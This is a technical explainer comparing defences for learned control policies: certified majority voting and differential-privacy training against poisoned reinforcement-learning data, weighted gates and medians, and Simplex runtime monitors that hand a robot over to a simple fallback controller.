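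The argument doesn't depend on why a policy changed its vote, so it also holds if eight policies have stuck or corrupted outputs. If a policy stops voting, the winning action loses a vote but the runner-up doesn't gain one, so the winning action survives the loss of any 17 policies. In the reliability model, a second expert helped only when the system detected a failure and switched. A vote works without detecting failures, so coverage doesn't limit it.

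But the guarantee is only that the action stays the same, so if 32 of the 50 policies vote for a bad action, the margin protects that action too.

### Voting over several steps

Wu and colleagues noticed that some states are much easier to attack than others because the policies disagree there. They therefore count votes from the last few steps as well as the current one. In their example, six policies split three to three between two actions, so one changed policy could decide the vote. But over the last seven steps, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. Each changed policy can move seven votes, which shifts the margin by up to 14, so two changed policies cannot overturn the margin of 30.

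Another version of the method picks the number of steps that gives the largest average margin. In the same example, it withstands only one changed policy, because changing two can make it pick a single step in which the attacker's action wins. Like a gate, a system that chooses which votes count gives an attacker something extra to manipulate.

The table shows results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values. In Freeway the player crosses a busy road, in Breakout the player returns a ball with a paddle, and Highway is a driving simulator. The last two columns give the average K that the vote could withstand at each step.

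| Environment | Score, one policy trained on all data | Score, vote at each step | Score, vote over four steps | Average K, vote at each step | Average K, vote over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Freeway players mostly keep moving forward, so the policies usually agree and old votes remain relevant. In Highway and Breakout, the best action changes quickly. When the Highway policies voted at each step, the car changed its action on about 56% of steps, compared with 26% when they combined votes from four steps. Old votes made the car slow to react, and its score fell by more than half without any gain in protection. The Breakout scores are less certain because the single policy's score varied widely over the 20 test runs.

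Wu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the total reward. For a given K, they work out which actions the attacker could make the vote choose in each state. If three actions have 32, 14 and 4 votes, and ties go against the winner, the attacker must change nine votes to get the second action and 14 to get the third. They then run a search that follows every possible action and records the lowest total reward.

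This requires an environment in which the same action always has the same result. The number of branches also grows so fast that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Even without an attack, the agent earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout in that time, so we can infer little about a whole game from these limits.

### Adding noise to training

A later method spreads the attacker's influence thinly over all the policies instead of confining it to a few. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to every training update, using a technique called differential privacy. Training then produces a random policy, and changing a few trajectories can only slightly alter the probability of any outcome. If D is the clean data and D′ the poisoned data, then for any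 set S of policies

P(policy from D′ is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(policy from D is in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small when there is plenty of noise and few changes. The same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If returns lie between 0 and b, and training on clean data gives an expected return of J, it follows that training on poisoned data gives at least

e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

With J = 16, b = 25, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed return is about 9.7. This guarantee also holds when actions are continuous or the environment is random, cases that COPA's search can't handle.

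Liu and colleagues still take a majority vote over 50 policies to choose between discrete actions, but each policy can learn from all the data instead of a fiftieth of it. Their guarantee is also statistical, and they estimated it at a confidence level of 99.9%.

On Freeway with moderate noise, an action could withstand 58.7 changed trajectories on average, compared with 10.1 for COPA at nearly the same score (16.6 and 16.4). The advantage on Breakout was small, at 7.6 against 6.6. Noise also lowers performance. The same training without noise scored 20.1 on Freeway.

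Liu and colleagues report that an attacker can poison up to 7% of the Freeway trajectories without halving the guaranteed performance, compared with 0.008% for Wu and colleagues' COPA. Those percentages seem to come from datasets of very different sizes, 976 trajectories for Liu and colleagues and 121,892 for COPA, so the difference in counts is smaller, about 70 trajectories against 10. These counts aren't quite equivalent either, because Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change and Wu and colleagues count it as two.

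Both guarantees assume that the attacker can change only a limited amount of the training data. Neither covers changes to the observations during use, which reach every voter at once. A vote also can't correct a correlated failure, such as one caused by a reward that is wrong in every recording.

### What learned weights do to the guarantee

Suppose a gate gives each policy's vote a weight, and the weights sum to one. In the worst case, K failures make the K heaviest supporters of the winning action switch to the runner-up. The action is safe only if its lead in weight is more than twice the combined weight of those K policies. With 50 equal weights, this is the original rule that the lead must be more than 2K votes. But if one policy has a weight of 0.55, even a unanimous vote isn't safe, because that policy's failure alone can make the wrong action win by 0.55 to 0.45.

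A weighted median has the same problem. It sorts the experts' commands and takes the one at which the running total of the weights reaches one half. Suppose experts with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 send a motor the commands −1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first is broken. The median is −1, so the broken expert controls the motor. A weighted average would give −0.17, which is also wrong but less extreme. Trained gates often put more than half the weight on one expert, and Cheng and colleagues used an entropy penalty to encourage this in their robot-arm experiments.

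A gate trained on all the trajectories also invalidates the first step in the proof, because changing a single trajectory can alter the gate and, through it, the weight of every expert. Training the experts on separate parts of the data then no longer limits the damage to K votes.

Software could restore part of the guarantee by capping the weights after the gate computes them and redistributing the excess among the experts below the cap. If the gate itself has not failed, a cap of c limits K failed experts to at most Kc of the weight. If all the experts agreed before the failures, the action is safe as long as Kc is less than one half. A cap of 0.2 would therefore tolerate two failures.

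In practice, specialists won't be unanimous. If only two experts can handle stairs, a cap of 0.2 limits them to 0.4 of the weight, and the others can outvote them even when nothing has failed. To withstand K failures when all the unsuitable experts vote for the same wrong action, the number m of suitable experts must satisfy

(m − K) c > 1/2

With c = 0.2 and K = 1, each state needs four experts that can handle it, so in a mixture of eight, each expert must learn half of the task on average. A cap therefore makes the gate less dangerous only if the designer gives up much of the specialisation that justified having a gate.

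### Medians and continuous commands

For motor commands, a designer could replace the plain average with an unweighted median. If five policies send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −10, the average is −1.24 but the median is 0.9. With an odd number of policies, the median lies between the working policies' lowest and highest commands as long as fewer than half of the policies fail.

That range can include bad commands, and a median can fail at an obstacle just as an average can. If two policies steer left with −1, two steer right with +1, and the fifth is stuck at 0, the median is 0, which is straight ahead. A vote between "left" and "right" would at least choose a side, although it might choose the other side at the next step.

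Taking the median separately for each joint can also produce a movement that no policy proposed. If three policies each bend a different pair of a leg's three joints, two of the policies bend each joint, so the median command bends all three joints and the leg may fold up.

### Handing control to a simple controller

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe the Simplex architecture, which combines two unlike controllers, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller stands by, and may do no more than stop the machine. A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover.

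The states from which a controller can recover form its region of attraction. For a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, Nesti and colleagues approximated this region as

xᵀPx < 1

where x lists how far two angles and their speeds are from the balanced position, and P is a matrix computed in advance from a model. The left-hand side is zero when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor then hands control to the simple controller. It hands control back only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

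*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

The researchers simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths to find the region where it works. From the states they accepted as safe, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They set the limit at 0.631 metres because the robot can travel 5 centimetres before the monitor's next check. After a switch, the fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it needed to return to the path.

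They tested a fully trained policy and one whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe. The table gives results over 30 runs on a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Under-trained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
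| Under-trained policy with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept even the bad policy within the 1-metre limit. But on this track the fallback alone stayed closer to the path and was almost as fast, so the learned policy added almost nothing. A conventional controller in the same comparison also stayed within the limit and averaged 0.949 metres per second. On a gently curving track, the trained policy rarely needed the fallback and, with Simplex, was about 9% faster than the fallback alone.

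The 0.936 metres is also well above the 0.681 metres that the simulations predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to sharp corners, which created situations that their random paths hadn't covered. The robot stayed within the limit only because there was room to spare, so testing a fallback in simulation doesn't give the same assurance as a proof that covers every path.

### What the monitor has to catch

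A monitor of this kind checks the state of the machine rather than the health of the policy. It can therefore respond to a plausible but wrong command once that command starts to push the machine towards the edge of the safe region. It responds in the same way whether the cause is a broken expert, a gating error or a poisoned policy.

The monitor has to act early enough, because one bad command could put the machine in a state it can't recover from before the next check. Ideally, the monitor should therefore predict the next state. *Learning When to Act* (2026) does this for a reinforcement-learning policy and switches to a precomputed controller's action whenever the predicted value of a safety-critical quantity crosses a threshold. The threshold leaves the backup enough motor power to recover. Nesti and colleagues did not use prediction on their pendulum because computing time was limited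 and their estimate of the safe region was cautious.

They regard classifying an unsafe state as safe as the monitor's most dangerous error, because it leaves the faulty controller in control, while a false alarm only reduces performance.

Their second test used a small wheeled rover that a policy trained by reinforcement learning steered along a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles, and the monitor lowered the permitted speed in stages as the rover got closer, then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In another run, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover still completed the course. These runs were demonstrations and did not measure how often the system fails.

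The monitor and the simple controller ran in a separate part of the computer, which an attack on the neural network's software could not reach. They also used only the laser scanner, not the camera. But the learned policy depended on the same scanner, so a wrong distance reading could have caused errors in all three.

### Gates, votes and fallbacks compared

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) presents the architecture as a way to address shared design faults. It notes that copies of a learned component are vulnerable to such faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors makes them less likely. The fallback can be very different from the controller it replaces because it has an easier job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't have to provide the same functions. For example, if a robot is climbing stairs, a fallback may only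 need to keep it from falling, while a stand-in expert in a mixture would have to continue the climb.

| | Learned gate | Equal vote | Monitored fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to work | The gate and an expert that suits the state | Enough policies to keep a good action ahead | The monitor, the fallback and their sensors |
| What each part must be able to do | An expert needs only its share of the task | Every policy needs the whole task | The fallback needs only to keep the machine safe |
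| What the system must detect | Which expert suits the state, and whether it has failed | Nothing | That the machine is approaching an unsafe state |
| What runs at each step | The gate and the selected experts | Every policy | The learned policy and the monitor, with the fallback ready |
| What gets past it | A wrong choice by the gate | An error that most policies share | A danger the monitor misses or the fallback can't handle |

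How often a system fails can depend heavily on what it must detect. Suppose a monitor watches the single policy from the reliability model, which fails 5% of the time. If the monitor recognises 90% of these failures early enough and the fallback succeeds in 95% of those cases, unsafe failures drop to about 0.7%. In the earlier example, adding a second expert and a gate that fails 1% of the time reduced failures only to 3.13%. The 90% and 95% figures are invented, and they are plausible only because the fallback's task is so much easier.

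The two results also measure different things. The mixture succeeds when it completes the task, while a fallback that stops the robot keeps it safe but leaves the task unfinished. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes existing methods for mainly preventing collisions and similar dangers without checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

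One response is to provide several fallbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) switch among simple controllers according to the situation, which gives the learned policy more room to act. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. This switching resembles a gate, but it depends on calculated safe regions instead of learned weights.

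### When a learned gate is the better choice

A gate is the better choice when no single policy can do the whole task well, because voting can't create a skill that most of the voters lack. A vote among several of the single policies that Wan and colleagues tested would probably have failed on the most awkward objects. Splitting the training data among the voters adds to the problem, because each learns from only a fraction of the examples. In the Freeway experiments of Wu and colleagues, a few of the policies trained this way failed to learn the game.

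A gate with hard routing is also better when computing power is limited, because a vote has to run every policy at each step. An episode of Breakout took 2 seconds with one policy and 108 seconds with 50 policies and the most elaborate voting rule. Three or five voters would need much less computation, but even five can never guarantee an action against more than two changed votes.

Some machines also have no simple safe action. The rover can stop almost anywhere, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-stride falls over. Nesti and colleagues note that methods for calculating which states a system can reach scale poorly to complex machines, so the designer of a walking robot may be unable to establish where a fallback works. In that case, a gate with overlapping experts may be the best protection available if the states are easy to tell apart and the gate has passed enough tests on them.

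Where a fallback does exist, the designer can use it together with a gate. Simplex requires no guarantees from the complex controller, so that controller can be a mixture of experts. If the mixture fails 3.13% of the time and the monitor and fallback work as well as in the example above, the rate of unsafe failures drops to about 0.45%. The designer can then train the gate for performance, because its mistakes are dangerous only when the monitor misses them or the fallback can't recover.
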